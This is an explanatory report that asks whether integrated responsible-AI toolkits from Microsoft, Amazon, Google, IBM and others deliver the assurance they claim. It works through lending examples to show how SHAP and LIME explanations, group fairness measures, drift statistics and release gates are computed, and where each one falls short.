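# Do integrated responsible-AI toolkits deliver the assurance they claim?

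## What these toolkits are and what they promise

An integrated responsible-AI toolkit is a software library or platform that combines explanations, fairness checks and drift monitoring for predictive models. A predictive model estimates an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, from recorded facts about a case. Banks, hospitals and marketing departments use such models to decide who gets a loan, a follow-up appointment or a discount. Cloud companies, start-ups, an IT services firm and one government have built these toolkits since about 2018, and several of them say the checks make a model trustworthy, fair or ready for regulators.

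A bank might train a model on ten years of past loans. The model estimates each new applicant's chance of default, and the bank approves everyone whose estimate is below a cut-off.

An explanation shows the bank which inputs affected a particular score. For one rejected applicant, it might show that a high level of debt lowered the score the most, a short credit history lowered it somewhat, and a steady job raised it slightly. Specialists call this kind of explanation a feature attribution because it attributes part of the score to each input. It describes only the model's behavior, so the bank learns that a short credit history lowered the score, but not whether short histories lead to default or whether the bank should use them.

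A fairness check compares a model's decisions across groups defined by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Suppose a loan model approves 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women. The check measures the gap between these approval rates, called selection rates, but doesn't identify its cause, which might be the women's credit histories, old discrimination preserved in the loan records, or a badly chosen input.

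A drift monitor runs after the model is released. It compares this month's applications with those in the training data and raises an alert when they differ by more than a set amount, perhaps because the bank has begun to advertise to the self-employed. This change in the inputs is called data drift. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the true outcome, as when interest rates rise and a debt that borrowers used to manage easily becomes hard to repay. The bank cannot measure concept drift directly until it knows who repaid, which takes months or years.

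### From separate libraries to bundles

These checks began as separate pieces of research software. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simpler model to the cases around it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee followed in 2017 with SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. In 2018 IBM released AI Fairness 360, a collection of fairness measures and methods for narrowing gaps between groups. Microsoft developed Fairlearn, which does similar work. A data scientist who wanted explanations, group comparisons and monitoring had to install several packages and carry data between them by hand.

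Microsoft combined its own tools into the Responsible AI Toolbox, an open-source collection whose main screen is the Responsible AI dashboard. It introduced the dashboard in December 2021 and made it generally available in its Azure cloud in November 2022, according to Minsoo (2022), in *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning*. Most of the tools already existed. Microsoft attributes the fairness component to Fairlearn and the explanations to the InterpretML package. DiCE supplies counterfactuals, the smallest changes to an applicant's details that would reverse the decision, and EconML estimates cause and effect from historical data.

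Amazon divided the work between two parts of SageMaker, its machine-learning service. SageMaker Clarify measures bias and produces explanations, and SageMaker Model Monitor tracks models in live use. Google's Vertex AI platform likewise pairs Vertex Explainable AI with a monitoring service. According to IBM, its Watson OpenScale puts fairness, accuracy, drift and explanation settings in a single dashboard, and its explanation methods include SHAP and LIME. IBM now sells OpenScale both separately and as part of watsonx.governance, a larger governance product. That product also includes factsheets, which, according to IBM's *AI Governance*, automatically collect a model's details and test results from the first idea through to production.

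Smaller makers followed the same pattern. Fiddler and Arthur, two American start-ups, sell platforms for monitoring models on any cloud. In 2022 Singapore's media and technology regulator launched AI Verify, which combines technical tests with a questionnaire about how an organisation built and manages its model. Infosys, the Indian IT services company, offers a toolkit for both text-generating and predictive models. The OECD's *Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit*, an entry in an international catalogue of such tools, lists security, fairness and explainability for the predictive models but no drift monitoring, so by a strict definition Infosys offers only part of an integrated toolkit for them.

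### The case for integration

One reason the makers give for bundling tools is that it saves labour. Microsoft says that data scientists have no central place to learn about the tools, that they must reshape their data each time they switch tools, and that the results are hard to compare or share.

Another reason to combine the tools is that the properties they assess depend on one another. In *Demo*, the announcement of a presentation of the toolbox, Nushi, Sameki and Sharma (2021) wrote that existing tools each assess fairness, explainability or errors, but "these properties are not independent", and a practitioner may need several tools to find a problem, diagnose it and act on it. For example, knowing that the lending model has a gap of 15 points between men and women is not enough for the bank to fix it. If explanations show that length of credit history accounts for most of the low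 scores among women, the bank has something to investigate. The gap may also change after release. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* explains that bias can appear or grow worse in a live model when the people it scores differ from the people in the training data. The bank therefore has to monitor the model to know whether the fairness result from the day of approval still holds.

Minsoo walks through a complete example in which an imaginary model scores programmers from 0 to 10 and gives those who score 7 or more access to a language model. The error analysis finds most mistakes among programmers who live in Antarctica, do not write in C, PHP or Swift, and seldom contribute to shared code. The data view shows that Antarctic programmers mostly have low scores in the historical records, as do programmers who indent with tabs. The explanation component then ranks the choice between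 tabs and spaces as the most important input, and the counterfactual component suggests that a low scorer switch to spaces. The user can save a group of cases in one component and open it in another, so each step narrows the search for the next.

A correction that helps one group can hurt another, so repair also depends on measurement. Responsible AI Tracker's *How This Extension Works With Responsible AI Toolbox* therefore describes a loop in which users diagnose the failure in the dashboard, apply a correction to the affected group, and then measure every group again to confirm that the correction did not harm the others.

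A bundle probably saves time. The argument from dependence also implies the stronger claim that people who use joined checks will catch harms that people using the same checks in separate windows would miss. Minsoo's walkthrough cannot show whether this is true, because the programmers are synthetic and nobody tried the same problem with separate tools.

### What the bundles contain in 2026

The table covers four stages in a model's life: data preparation, training and testing, approval for release, and live use. A dash means that the makers' descriptions cited here assign no check to that stage, though the product may still have one.

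| Toolkit | Data | Training | Approval | Live use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Azure Machine Learning | Charts of over- and under-represented groups | Fairness, errors, explanations, counterfactuals, causal analysis | PDF scorecard with targets the user sets | Drift in inputs and predictions, data quality; attribution drift and accuracy in preview | Dashboard available, for models of tabular data only |
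| Amazon: SageMaker Clarify and Model Monitor | Bias measures on the training data | Bias measures on predictions, SHAP attributions | Check step in the release pipeline, stored reports | Data quality, accuracy, bias drift, attribution drift | Closed to new customers |
| Google: Vertex AI | – | Feature attributions | – | Drift in inputs and in attributions | Explanations shut down in March 2027 |
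| IBM: watsonx.governance with OpenScale | Factsheet opened at the idea stage | Accuracy on labelled test data, fairness, SHAP or LIME explanations | Factsheet with test results for audits | Accuracy, fairness and drift against thresholds | Available, also for generative models |
| OECD entry: Infosys toolkit | – | Fairness, explainability, security | – | – | Available, also for generative models |

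Azure has all three kinds of check, but its built-in monitoring does not combine them after release. The fairness component is part of the dashboard, which data scientists run on a test dataset. For live models, Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists built-in signals for drift, data quality, attributions and accuracy, but none for fairness. A bank that wanted a monthly alert on the gap in approval rates between groups would have to write a custom signal.

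Amazon closed two of the five bundles, Clarify and Model Monitor, to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for existing customers. AWS's *Clarify availability change* tells customers to compute the bias measures themselves with general-purpose data libraries and to install SHAP directly, since Clarify used that library for its attributions. For monitoring, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* points to sample code built around Evidently AI, an open-source drift package.

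Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later. It suggests SHAP and LIME as replacements. Model Monitoring was not on Google's list of deprecated features in July 2026, but its attribution monitoring runs on models with Explainable AI switched on, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*. The shutdown will presumably end attribution monitoring too, unless Google finds another source of attributions.

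AWS still recommends that customers join their checks by logging bias drift and attribution drift in the same pipeline as their other monitors, with shared alerts and version records. Customers now write and maintain this integration themselves, which weakens the argument from saved labour but does not affect the argument from dependence.

New development has moved towards models that generate text, which helps a bank with a lending model less than a company with a chatbot. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced general availability for evaluations and continuous monitoring in Foundry, its platform for generative AI. The older open-source toolbox seems less active. In December 2025 *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox*, its page in Good First Issue's third-party index of code projects, gave February 2025 as the date of the last code change. Two of the seven sample monitoring systems that Amazon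 offers in place of Model Monitor judge the safety and quality of generated text. Amazon also warns that Bedrock Evaluations, its managed service for testing language models, does not replace bias detection or explanation for predictive models.

### Which stages and which people the tools serve

The toolkits are part of a much larger set of governance tools, most of which also focus on the middle stages of a model's life cycle. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with 1,313 papers and identified 226 tools, ranging from code libraries to questionnaires. They sorted the tools by nine stages of development and six roles, and recorded whether each tool's makers had offered any evidence that it was usable or effective. Makers had done so for only 82 tools (36.3%), leaving 144 without such evidence (the paper's text gives 151,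 which is inconsistent with its other figures).

Of the 82 validated tools, 59.8% address statistical modelling, 53.7% data processing, 26.8% monitoring and 23.2% deployment. Only 17.1% address what the review calls value proposition, the early question of whether an AI component would improve on the present way of deciding. The split by role is more uneven: 78.0% of the validated tools serve developers, 18.3% organisational leaders, 11.0% end-users and 9.8% the communities that a model affects. In the bank example, many of these tools would serve the engineer who built the model, but very few would serve the loan officer who reads the score or the applicant who is refused.

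The reviewers counted even a hypothetical case study or a test of the code as validation, so 36.3% is a generous estimate of how many tools come with evidence of a benefit in practice. However, they looked only at what makers reported, and outside researchers have since studied some of the tools recorded as unvalidated. The sample also excludes tools built for a single explanation method and is not a sample of integrated toolkits, so its percentages describe the market around integrated toolkits rather than the quality of those toolkits.

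Kuehnert and colleagues criticise the field as fragmented, but the integration they have in mind is broader than bundling tools into a shared dashboard. They give the example of a study of child abuse hotline screening, in which different workers made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. A fair score can therefore lead to unfair treatment that measuring the model alone would not reveal. The only two validated tools in the review that cover all nine stages, an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft, both consist of questions for people to answer.

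### Assurance and three strengths of claim

The reviewers warn that untested tools can create a "false sense of assurance". Assurance here means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, backed by evidence that others can inspect. The property must be specific enough that the claim could prove false, such as "women and men with equal ability to repay get approved at equal rates" rather than "the model is responsible". The evidence must bear on that property, and someone other than the maker or the bank, such as an auditor or a court, must be able to examine it.

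Toolkit makers differ widely in how much assurance they claim to offer. The weakest claim is that the toolkit computes its measures correctly. A stronger claim is that it finds problems in time for someone to prevent harm. The strongest is that a model which passes the checks is fair, safe or lawful. Each stronger claim needs evidence beyond what supports the weaker one. For example, a toolkit may correctly compute a gap in approval rates between groups, but only after a year of bad decisions. Even if it finds the gap on the first day, someone qualified still has to judge whether the gap is lawful.

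Amazon's parting advice to Clarify users covers only calculation. AWS calls the bias measures "standardized arithmetic, not a library dependency", a notably modest description of a product it once sold as a managed service. It says anyone can reproduce the measures from counts of decisions and outcomes, and an outsider with the same data could check that claim in an afternoon.

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, a paper by the system's makers, Tan, Donini and Kenthapadi, says that the system "automatically detects data, concept, bias, and feature attribution drift" in real time and alerts owners so that they can correct the model. Whether it does so early enough depends on factors outside the software, including the alert threshold someone chooses and when outcome data become available. The default thresholds in Amazon's replacement samples differ widely. The sample for batch predictions sends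 an alert when more than 30% of the inputs have drifted, while a lighter sample for live endpoints uses 5%. For a lending model with 20 inputs, that is the difference between seven drifting inputs and two. Azure's accuracy signals require a record of what actually happened, which the bank will not have for its newest loans, and Microsoft still labels those signals as previews, "not recommended for production workloads".

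Verdicts appear mostly in general product descriptions. IBM's *Evaluating AI models* says its approach "ensures that models are free from bias". IBM's *Monitor the model with Watson OpenScale* promises outcomes "free from harmful bias and drift" and adds that the software can automatically generate a "de-biased" version of a model. The Infosys entry in the OECD catalogue refers to "ensuring trustworthiness and transparency". A monitor cannot literally keep outcomes free from drift, because drift happens in the world and the monitor only detects it.

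The strongest numerical claim comes from Microsoft's *Responsible AI & Governance Toolkit*, a web page which states that bias detection and fairness optimisation "reduce discrimination risk by 90-95%". The page cites no study, gives no baseline and does not define discrimination risk. Its last line says that Microsoft's Copilot assistant drafted the text and human reviewers refined it. The page is a poor guide to what Microsoft's engineers believe, but it shows that claims about a toolkit can go far beyond what its measures support.

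Microsoft's technical documentation makes more cautious claims, but it also comes close to promising a verdict on the model. Microsoft says the scorecard, a PDF summary of the dashboard's results, helps "achieve compliance, and build trust". Minsoo explains that stakeholders can use it to decide whether a model is ready for release by comparing the model's results with target values. The user sets those values. In Minsoo's sample configuration, the only target is that predictions on a scale from 0 to 10 be off by no more than 2 on average. There is no fairness target, so a model could meet every target on such a scorecard and still exclude an entire group of people.

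These promises come with caveats. The OECD says it has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools in its catalogue. NimblePros' *Beyond the Prompt, Part 5* (2026), a consultancy's comparison of the three big clouds, notes that their fairness and explanation tools return scores, which customers must then turn into reports that stakeholders can read. AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify* lists questions for customers to ask over a model's life. They include whether the training data represent different groups, which customers can answer by counting, and "Is an algorithm an ethical solution to the problem?", for which Clarify has no measure.

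## How each check is computed and how the toolkits join them

Amazon describes its bias measures as arithmetic, and most of the other checks are also simple enough to work by hand on a small example. In the invented example used here, a bank's lending model has two inputs, income and debt. The bank converts the estimated chance of default into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer borrowers, and approves everyone above a cut-off.

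### Explaining one score

An applicant scores 0.50 and the bank refuses her. The bank is choosy, since past applicants average only 0.40. SHAP takes the 0.10 between her score and that average and divides it between her income and her debt. For this it needs the model's average output in four situations:

- 0.40 when the model has neither her income nor her debt
- 0.55 when it has only her income
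- 0.30 when it has only her debt
- 0.50 when it has both

Her income adds 0.15 if it comes first (from 0.40 to 0.55) and 0.20 if it comes second (from 0.30 to 0.50). SHAP averages the two, giving income an attribution of +0.175. Her debt subtracts 0.10 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, for an average of −0.075. The two attributions add up to 0.10, the difference between her prediction and the average prediction.

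With more inputs the software has to average over more orders. The general formula, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among its players, gives input *j* the credit

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(J-|S|-1)!}{J!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the full set of *J* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when the model has only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half. A model with 20 inputs has just over a million groups, so the software often estimates the sum from a sample of them, and two runs on the same applicant can give slightly different answers. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces this variation to the sampling of groups,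 the sampling of the data that fill in for absent inputs, and the training of the model.

The model cannot run without a debt figure, so SHAP must supply one. It usually combines the applicant's income with the debts of many other people, taken from a background dataset, and averages the model's outputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the rule for filling in absent inputs the value function and describe it as often the most consequential choice in this family of methods. One rule draws debts from everyone in the background data, while another draws them only from people with incomes similar to the applicant's. The two rules are certain to agree only when income and debt are unrelated, which is unlikely among real borrowers.

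Credit data make the problem worse because some inputs determine others. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of a card's utilisation, which is its balance divided by its limit. If the software replaces the balance with another applicant's but leaves the limit and utilisation unchanged, it scores a record that no applicant could have. They avoid this by treating the three inputs as one block. They also show that the result depends on the scale used for averaging. If a model gives two equally likely borrowers default chances of 50% and 98%, the average of the probabilities is 74%, but averaging on the log-odds scale that many credit models use and then converting back gives 88%.

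The background data also serve as the baseline from which SHAP measures every contribution. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), a paper on an open-source toolkit, demonstrates the effect with a model that adds four numbers, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background of zeros, each number's attribution is the number itself. Against 100 random rows of values between 0 and 10, which average about 5, the attributions are roughly −4, −3, −2 and −1, so even the 4, which contributed most to the sum, appears to have reduced it.

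Changing the baseline can change the main reason given for refusing the applicant, even when her record and the model stay the same. Suppose the bank compares her with people who only just passed, whose scores average 0.60. Her income combined with their debts gives an average score of 0.52, and her debt combined with their incomes gives 0.58. Income now gets −0.08 and debt −0.02. Both calculations are correct, but against all applicants her income helped her and her debt was the only mark against her, whereas against those who just passed her income is the main reason for the refusal.

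US credit rules require a lender to state the principal reasons for a refusal, but they allow more than one comparison for identifying those reasons. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the official interpretation gives two examples, comparing the applicant either with applicants at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants. Even among applicants who just passed, the choice of comparison group can change the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious missed payment who was using 53% of her available credit. The missed payment was the leading reason when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed. When she was compared with those whose payment histories were more like hers, who used 27% of their credit on average, the leading reason was her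 use of credit.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change the attributions. Google's guidance, cited in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), recommends a single baseline only when there is an informative value to compare with. A lender arguably has one, because the cut-off is a real dividing line, but the applicant's report should still name the comparison group.

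LIME instead makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, with a little more income in one and a little less debt in another, and has the model score each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and reports the formula's coefficients. For this applicant it might report that each extra 1,000 of income raises the score by 0.01 and each extra 1,000 of debt lowers it by 0.02. These coefficients estimate how small changes to her record would change her score, and they need not add up to the difference between her score and anyone else's.

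LIME's hidden choice is the size and shape of the neighbourhood from which it draws the copies. If the model's score jumps at a certain income, a narrow neighbourhood around that income produces a steep slope, while a wide one smooths out the jump. LIME is nonetheless closely related to the Shapley method. Sarpong and Commey note that, with the right weights, a regression of this general kind computes the Shapley values.

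### Comparing groups

The bank checks fairness using 1,000 past borrowers (600 men and 400 women) whose loans have all ended, so it knows who repaid. It runs the new model on their old applications to see which ones the model would have approved.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the test data | 600 | 400 |
| Repaid | 420 | 280 |
| Model approves, borrower repaid | 336 | 168 |
| Model approves, borrower defaulted | 24 | 12 |
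| All approvals | 360 | 180 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| False discovery rate | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the selection rates, 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. The adverse impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher, 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Both measures use the same two rates, but they can lead to different conclusions. Approval rates of 0.20 for men and 0.05 for women would also differ by 0.15, but the ratio would fall to 0.25, meaning women would be a quarter as likely as men to get a loan.

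The usual threshold for the ratio is 0.80, from the "four-fifths" rule that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978 and that toolkit users have borrowed for other purposes. The difference has no equally established threshold, but AWS uses an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1 in an example for its monitor. The bank's model fails both tests.

Selection rates ignore whether the people approved could repay. Equalised odds takes repayment into account by requiring equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. In lending, the true positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the model approves. Here it approves 336 of 420 such men (0.80) and 168 of 280 such women (0.60), so a woman who would have repaid is twice as likely to be refused as a man who would have repaid. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model approves, which is 24 of 180 men (0.13)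 and 12 of 120 women (0.10). Microsoft's Fairlearn can summarise equalised odds as the larger of the two gaps, which here is the 0.20 gap in true positive rates.

The false discovery rate instead starts from the decision and measures the share of approvals that turn out badly. It is 24 of 360 for men and 12 of 180 for women, or one in 15 for both. A bank that looked only at this measure would conclude that the model treats the sexes alike, since an approved woman is as risky as an approved man. Measures can also disagree with other numbers than these, because mathematical results limit which measures a model can satisfy together.

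The bank must therefore choose among the many measures the toolkits offer. IBM's AI Fairness 360 has over 71, along with nine methods for reducing bias, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022). The paper also reports that IBM says the toolkit suits only allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. The lending model meets this restriction, but many other models do not.

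### Measuring drift

The drift monitor's reference window is usually the training data, and its current window might be last month's applications. Suppose the bank divides applicants into four income bands that each held a quarter of the training data, and last month's applicants had higher incomes.

| Income band | Reference share | Current share | Gap in cumulative share | Contribution to the index |
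|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 35% | 0 | 0.034 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Here the gap is largest at the top of the second-lowest income band. 50% of the training applicants were in the bottom two bands, compared with 35% of last month's, so the statistic is 0.15. If the software used the raw incomes, it would check the gap at every income and might find a slightly larger one.

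The population stability index, or PSI, adds up a term for each band:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j}(p_j-q_j)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right)$$

where *p* is the current share and *q* the reference share. The lowest band contributes (0.15 − 0.25) × ln(0.15/0.25), or 0.051, and the four terms add up to about 0.105. Neither statistic shows the direction of the change. If last month's applicants had been poorer by the same pattern, with 35% in the lowest band and 15% in the highest, both numbers would be identical, though the consequences for the bank would be very different.

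*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis. In his example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 signals a material change that may require a new model. The bank's value is 0.105, so by this rule it should investigate. Lewis did not derive the thresholds from a defined size of shift or from the chance of a false alarm, and they don't depend on how many applicants the bank has.

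Sample size matters because random variation alone pushes the index above zero, and it does so more in small samples. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of applicants approximately follows a chi-square distribution whose average is the number of bands minus one. With ten bands and 50 applicants, the expected index is about 9/50, or 0.18, which is well inside the zone for investigation. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several cases. With 50 applicants, ten bands and no real change, the index exceeded 0.25 in 24% of the datasets, which would have led the bank to rebuild a sound model.

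By contrast, with 500 applicants and a real shift of 0.1 on the same scale, the index almost never crossed 0.25. Potgieter and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect change. It is partly a matter of definition, since a true value of 0.1 is only on the border of Lewis's middle zone and a precise estimate should stay near 0.1. The threshold is wrong only if a shift of that size is serious enough to justify a new model, which the index cannot determine.

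Current products nevertheless use the rule of thumb. Arthur's *Population Stability Index (PSI) Metrics* recommends 10 or 20 bins and treats values below 0.1 as little or no shift, while the software computes a separate index for every five minutes of traffic. Few lenders receive enough applications in five minutes for that index to be meaningful. Arthur also divides the range between the lowest and highest reference values into bins of equal width. If the values are incomes, one millionaire in the training data could widen the range so much that nearly everyone else falls into the bottom bin, and the index would miss most changes within that bin.

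A better approach is to decide in advance how much change to tolerate. Potgieter and colleagues propose a statistic that divides each squared change in share by the reference share and adds the results. For the bank, this gives 0.10. The bank sets a tolerance, such as a shift of five percentage points in any band, and the alarm level depends on that tolerance, the number of bands and the number of applicants. Nigenda and colleagues applied the same principle when they built Amazon's Model Monitor. They wanted thresholds that non-experts could understand, so they used a test on the difference in means and a variant of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that measures the largest change in any one bar of a histogram. For the bank's incomes, that change is 0.10. Categories such as occupation have no mean, so only the histogram test applies to them.

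Each of these tests covers one input, so a monitor for 20 inputs runs 20 tests. Some false alarms are therefore likely unless the alert depends on how many inputs have drifted, as in Amazon's sample code. Input tests also don't measure whether the model's predictions have become worse, because that depends on who repays.

### Running every check on the same people

A toolkit can join the checks because they all use the same table. Each row holds one applicant's inputs, score, decision, group and attributions, with a space for the outcome. Filtering the table selects a subgroup, and the toolkit can recompute every measure on that subgroup's rows.

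Suppose the bank suspects that debt accounts for the approval gap between men and women, and filters for borrowers with high debts. The model approves 32 of the 160 women and 24 of the 120 men in this group, which is 20% of each. Among everyone else, it approves 148 of 240 women (62%) and 336 of 480 men (70%). If the women had high debts at the same rate as the men, the overall gap would shrink from 15 points to about 7. More than half of the gap is therefore associated with debt, but a gap remains among borrowers without high debts.

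The attributions can also break the same gap down by feature. Because SHAP values add up to each person's score, the differences between the groups' average SHAP values add up to the difference between their average scores. Suppose the men in the test data average 0.62 and the women 0.52. If debt adds an average of 0.10 to the men's scores and 0.02 to the women's, it accounts for 0.08 of the 0.10 gap, and income accounts for the other 0.02.

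Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, designed a monitor around this kind of reuse. They did most of the design work while two of them were employed at Fiddler, the monitoring start-up. Their system explains differences between groups using the attributions that a monitoring product already stores for each prediction, instead of computing new ones. To measure the differences, it sorts each group by score and divides it into equal bins. If the groups are men and women and the bins are tenths, it subtracts the average score of the women's lowest tenth from that of the men's lowest tenth, then does the same for each higher tenth.

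Unlike approval rates, the result does not depend on where the bank sets its cut-off. In a hypothetical example from Ghosh and colleagues, two groups have almost the same rate of positive predictions, about 95%, when the threshold is 10, but rates of 60% and 90% when it is 8. A check on decisions alone would find the gap only after the threshold changed.

### Tracking the ranking of inputs

Joining explanations to drift monitoring means computing attributions on live data and comparing them with those from training. Amazon's version, which existing customers can still use, works with the ranking of the inputs. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula:

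$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

In both sums, *a* is an input's attribution score in the training data. The bottom sum takes the inputs in the order they ranked in training, and the top sum takes them in the order they rank in live data. The logarithm gives lower-ranked inputs less weight. The value is 1 if the ranking is unchanged, and the monitor raises an alert if it falls below 0.90.

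Amazon's example is a college admissions model in which test scores, school grades and class rank had attributions of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05 in training. In live use the order is reversed. The numerator is 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2, or 0.716, and the denominator is 1.040. Their ratio is 0.69, so the monitor raises an alert.

The same rule can miss a complete reversal of the bank's two inputs. Suppose debt had an average attribution of 0.12 in training and income 0.08, and that income now ranks first. The result is 0.156/0.170, or 0.91, which doesn't trigger an alert. For a model with two inputs, a swap triggers an alert only if the lesser input's training attribution was less than about 62% of the greater one's. The formula uses only the order of the live attributions, not their size, so debt's influence could triple without changing the result as long as debt still ranked first.

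When an alert does come, it contains little to act on. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* shows that the log entry gives a single combined score, such as 0.76 against the threshold of 0.9. The entry has no field for the input responsible, so someone has to open the report to look for it.

Nigenda and colleagues recommend this join as an early sign of declining accuracy because it needs no outcomes. But as long as the model and the baseline stay the same, attributions can change only if the inputs change. If interest rates rise and the same kind of applicant starts to default more often, the attributions do not change.

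### Recomputing fairness on live decisions

To monitor fairness after release, the toolkit recalculates the chosen measure on each new window of decisions (two days in AWS's example). A small window might show a large gap by chance, so the toolkit resamples the decisions repeatedly, a method called the bootstrap, to calculate an interval that probably contains the true gap. It sends an alert only if that interval lies entirely outside the allowed range.

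This rule prevents many false alarms, but it can also miss large gaps. For example, if the bank approves 45% of 600 men and 30% of 400 women in a window of 1,000 applications, the gap is 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.21. The allowed range ends at 0.10, so the interval overlaps it and the monitor sends no alert. At these rates, the bank would need about 1,440 applications in one window before the whole interval was above 0.10. A lender that receives 100 applications a day would therefore need a window of about two weeks. With a two-day window, a gap of this size could continue indefinitely with almost no alerts.

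AWS suggests that customers who can no longer sign up for Model Monitor run the ordinary accuracy report separately for each group and log the selection and error rates. The customer sets the largest acceptable gap between groups and writes the alert. Unless the customer also adds a confidence interval, a small window of data will produce the false alarms that Model Monitor was designed to avoid.

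### Blocking a release

A deployment gate uses measurements to determine whether a new version of a model can go live. AWS's *Baseline calculation, drift detection and lifecycle with ClarifyCheck and QualityCheck steps* describes how this works in Amazon's pipelines. Each time a model is retrained, the pipeline computes bias measures, attributions and accuracy for the new version and compares them with the stored limits of the last approved version. If a measure violates its limit, the step fails, the pipeline stops, and the new version never enters the register of models available for release.

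AWS's *sagemaker.mlops.workflow.clarify_check_step*, the reference page for programmers, says that by default the check runs, a violation stops the pipeline, and the old limits stay in force. A user can change each of these settings with a single word. Skipping a check can be legitimate, for instance when the bank retrains because the live model has gone wrong and the old limits no longer make sense. A user can also have each new version replace the limits. Each version is then compared only with the one before it, so if the limits leave some slack, a gap could grow by a point or two at each retraining without ever failing the check.

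Google's open-source TFX software has a similar gate. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* explains that a new model is "blessed", or approved, if its measures are good enough, for example if its accuracy is no lower than that of the last blessed model. A separate component releases only blessed models. A relative rule like this guards against deterioration but lets through any faults the earlier model also had. If the bank's previous model had also had a gap of 15 points, the new one would pass.

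The choice of measure matters as much as the strictness of the gate. The bank's model would fail a gate that requires an adverse impact ratio of at least 0.80 but pass one that requires equal false discovery rates.

Researchers often propose gates of this sort. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how teams build such controls into live systems. Some of the designs translate legal and ethical requirements into rules that a program checks before each release. But the reviewers found that existing mechanisms usually cover isolated parts of a model's life and rarely connect live monitoring, the model's history and human responsibility in one continuous loop. The two screeners agreed only weakly on which full papers to include, so the selection involved a good deal of judgement. Still, the pattern fits the commercial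 products, where a person receives the live monitor's alert and decides whether to start the pipeline.

### Late outcomes and missing attributes

The joins work only when the table has the columns they require. The following requirements apply in live use.

| Check | Needs true outcomes | Needs protected attributes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP or LIME attributions | No | No |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, PSI | No | No |
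| Change in attribution ranking | No | No |
| Demographic parity difference, adverse impact ratio | No | Yes |
| Score gaps by quantile (FairCanary) | No | Yes |
| Accuracy | Yes | No |
| Equalised odds | Yes, including for people refused | Yes |
| False discovery rate | Yes, for people approved | Yes |

When outcomes arrive late, the software matches them to earlier predictions. In Model Monitor, as Nigenda and colleagues describe it, the customer attaches an identifier to each prediction request and later uploads the outcome under the same identifier. A separate job joins predictions and outcomes before the analysis runs. Amazon's replacement samples match late outcomes in the same way, and one of them by default sends an alert when accuracy falls below 0.80. The bank's model would trigger that alert immediately, because it classifies 768 of its 1,000 test borrowers correctly. Until outcomes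 arrive, the bank can run only the checks that don't need them.

Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a lender usually sees repayment only on accounts it opened. The bank can eventually calculate the false discovery rate, which concerns approved loans, but not the true positive rate, because it will never learn how many of the refused women would have repaid. The 20-point gap in the test data came from borrowers who had all received loans under an earlier policy. Once the new model makes the decisions, the bank cannot tell whether that gap has widened. If a toolkit computes equalised odds from the approved loans alone, the result is meaningless because every borrower counts as a positive decision, so the true and false positive rates are both 100% for both groups.

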